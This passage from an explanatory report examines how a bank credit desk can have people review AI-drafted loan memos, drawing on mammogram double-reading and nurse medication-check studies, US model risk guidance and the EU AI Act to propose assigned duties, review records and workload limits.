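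The physicians received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. A larger share of red lights would be false alarms at the desk, where serious errors are much rarer than in the trial. A green light could make the officer more confident in a wrong figure, because all three models may accept the same error.

The desk can reduce both risks by giving the officer specific warnings. The officer can see what to look up from a warning such as "Two analyses use different EBITDA figures", but not from a memo score of 82 out of 100.

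### What a second person adds

Hospitals have long had a second person check the first person's work. In many breast screening programmes, two specialists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms for which the two readers did not see each other's decisions. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612 and found 82 more cancers.

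The second reader therefore contributed 12 percent of the cancers found, along with 530 additional false alarms. The first reader recalled about five women for each cancer found, and the second recalled seven or eight for each additional one. The second check was still valuable, but its extra recalls were less often correct, probably because the first reader had already found the more obvious cancers.

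*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined whether hiding the first reader's decision affects the second reader's. Among 1.12 million women screened in England, the second reader did not see the first reader's decision in 34 percent of cases. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending for the first time, the second reader agreed 74.7 percent of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden. The difference matters because the screening centres sent disagreements to further readers, so a second reader who simply agreed could bypass that review.

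Second readers recalled about 2.3 percent of the women whom the first reader had not recalled, whether or not they saw the first reader's decision. This is mildly reassuring for a desk worried that reviewers relax after a clean check, although these second readers were trained specialists looking at the original images.

The study compared centres with different habits, so some of the effect may come from the centres themselves. Even first readers, who could not have seen a later decision, recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded. Cooper and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of cancers detected. They cite an earlier Dutch study in which blinded reading detected 83 percent of cancers and unblinded reading detected 76 percent, but that programme did not send disagreements to further readers.

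#### Checks that are not independent

The evidence on double-checking medicines is less encouraging. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a dose before one of them gives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. The nurses nearly always carried out the required double check, but rarely independently. The second nurse usually already had the first nurse's answer. These "primed" checks were no better than a single check at reducing the number of errors or their severity. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

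The study was observational, so the doses that received each kind of check may have differed in difficulty. The wider evidence is also weak. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks.

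Zhao and colleagues also examined why nurses skip or rush the checks. Common reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the risk is low. Checks can become routine, and each nurse may rely on the other to be careful. A junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. Most of these problems have equivalents at a bank, where an analyst with ten memos waiting may not want to challenge the colleague who brought in the customer.

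A person who is good at finding errors can still perform a formal check badly. In a hospital simulation in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff identified or avoided a median of six out of eight planted hazards, but completed only one of the seven steps of a proper double check. The most common step was checking the dose, and 48 percent did it. The bank therefore learns very little about what a reviewer did from a signature marked "checked".

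The mammogram readers and the nurses both made a second check, but the readers who found 82 more cancers had the original image and could not see the first answer. The desk should have its reviewer open the annual report and write down the EBITDA figure before reading the memo. This is the same sequential procedure proposed earlier for AI checkers, and support for using it with people is limited so far. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found no significant difference in how often people followed wrong AI advice when it appeared later rather than at the start, but it had few such cases.

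### What organisations do and what regulators ask of them

Many companies rely on weaker checks. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports that 56 percent of UK business leaders in a 2026 survey said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Only 29 percent said they verified AI output most of the time, while 31 percent said they checked it occasionally and 36 percent said they cross-checked it with a different AI tool.

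GWI, which ran the survey, sells consumer survey data, and its chief executive used the results to argue that companies need more evidence from real people. ITPro gives no sample size and wrongly describes the 26 percent who reported financial losses as "more than half". The survey is therefore better evidence that cross-checking with AI is common than of exactly how common it is.

#### Effective challenge and shared assumptions

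US banking regulators have long asked banks to check the statistical models they rely on. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to bring about changes.

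A loan reviewer must understand the accounts, have no interest in the deal and have the power to stop it. A junior analyst may meet the first two conditions but lack that power. The relationship manager has expertise and influence, but wants the loan to go through. An AI checker may find the error but have no authority, so its warning has an effect only if the bank requires a person to act on it.

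Under the guidance, banks should also assess risk in aggregate. Several models can fail together if they depend on each other or share assumptions, data or methods. For example, two of the three analyses that supported the $20 million loan relied on the same extraction table. A bank that uses the same language model for credit memos, fraud alerts and market reports would have this problem on a larger scale, because a single faulty update could affect all three even if each department had tested its own system. The bank therefore needs a central list of which systems share a model, a document store or a set of instructions.

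However, the Federal Reserve guidance does not cover the credit desk's AI pipeline. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would cover a traditional statistical model that predicts defaults, but not a language model that writes a memo about the prediction. The same footnote says that a bank's own risk management should still determine the controls for systems outside the guidance.

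The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank simply for failing to follow it, although they may act on unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its principles are still a sensible starting point for the desk, especially the principle that the quality of a review depends on its rigour, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation, so a separate validation department that approves whatever it receives would not provide effective challenge.

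In its 2026 sound practices on AI, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, covers human oversight, performance management and the use of AI to monitor other AI. The Board cannot bind banks, but national regulators can adopt its recommendations.

#### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties on human oversight apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also monitor the systems and keep their logs, generally for at least six months.

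The list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies. The memo on the packaging manufacturer would therefore not count as high-risk, but a similar pipeline for personal loans would. The EU has also postponed the duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as personal credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

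Article 26 makes training and authority separate requirements, a distinction that is useful to the desk even where the article doesn't apply. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had training, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. An officer who spots an error also needs time to investigate it and the authority to delay the loan.

### A division of duties for the credit memos

When GWI asked who is responsible if an AI-informed decision goes wrong, 34 percent of business leaders said responsibility is shared, 23 percent named the organisation, 22 percent the AI provider and 20 percent the employee who used the output. Shared responsibility can lead each person to assume that someone else has checked, as sometimes happens among nurses. The desk should assign each check to a named person and decide in advance what that person has the authority to stop.

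| Person | What they check | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline manager | Model versions, instructions and document updates | A change to the pipeline |
| Reviewing analyst | Decisive figures, covenants and alarms | A memo |
| Credit officer | The reasoning, any dissent and the case for lending | A loan |
| Independent risk reviewer | Planted-error results and a random sample of finished memos | The whole pipeline |

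The relationship manager can answer questions and supply documents, but can't clear an alarm or release a stopped memo. The reviewing analyst's bonus shouldn't depend on how many loans the bank makes. The Federal Reserve guidance warns about this kind of conflict of interest between model developers and validators. Similarly, the pipeline manager shouldn't decide whether the pipeline is safe to restart.

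The independent reviewer needs written conditions for stopping the pipeline, such as a confirmed rise in material errors or a sharp fall in recall on planted omissions. The bank must set these limits itself, since no agreed thresholds emerged from the workshops in Rao and colleagues' NIST report. The bank also needs a manual process for urgent loans. Without one, a stoppage would halt all lending, and managers would be under strong pressure to keep the pipeline running.

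#### What to record

The record should show what each person did, not just that they approved the memo. For the packaging manufacturer, it would include:

- the EBITDA, total debt and covenant limits that the analyst wrote down before opening the memo, with page references;
- each alarm, who cleared it and which document settled it;
- any change to the recommendation, and the evidence that prompted it;
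- the credit officer's decision, including the reason for overruling any dissent;
- the time each person spent on the review.

These records let reviewers investigate a bad loan without relying on memory. They can also reveal automation bias before a loan goes bad. If an analyst's figures match the memo in every case, including memos with planted errors, the analyst is probably copying the memo. An officer who approves every memo in four minutes is probably not reading the sources, but speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a small loan to a familiar customer may take little time to review.

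#### How much one reviewer can examine

Checking all 1,000 of the desk's weekly claims against their sources would take 83 hours at five minutes per claim. One person can't do that properly, and assigning it anyway would encourage nominal checks like the nurses'. The analyst should instead look up the eight or so figures and conditions that determine the risk grade, while programs check the routine numbers.

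| Work on one memo | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Record eight decisive items from the sources | 40 |
| Compare them with the memo and read it for omissions and weak reasoning | 40 |
| Clear three alarms | 15 |
| Write down the result and reasons | 10 |
| Total | 105 |

Reviewing twenty memos would take 35 hours. If an analyst has 25 hours a week for careful review after meetings, questions and breaks, they can handle about 14 memos. The desk therefore needs a second reviewer for at least part of the week. If one person had to review all 20, each memo would get only 75 minutes, and the reviewer could most easily cut the 40 minutes spent on the sources without anyone noticing.

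The times are assumptions, so the desk should measure its own. It should also test whether reviewers find fewer errors on busy days by adding memos with planted errors to their ordinary work. The safeguards for the earlier tests apply here too. With two such memos a week, split evenly between quiet and busy days, the desk would need about a year to distinguish a drop in recall from 80 to 60 percent from random variation. The planted errors would also give reviewers something to find more often than once every three weeks, which may help them stay alert.

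When more memos arrive than the reviewers can handle, the credit officer should decide which loans wait. Small renewals with no new debt could get a shorter review, provided the risk reviewer samples them separately. For a loan as large as the packaging manufacturer's, the analyst should still open the annual report and the existing loan agreement.
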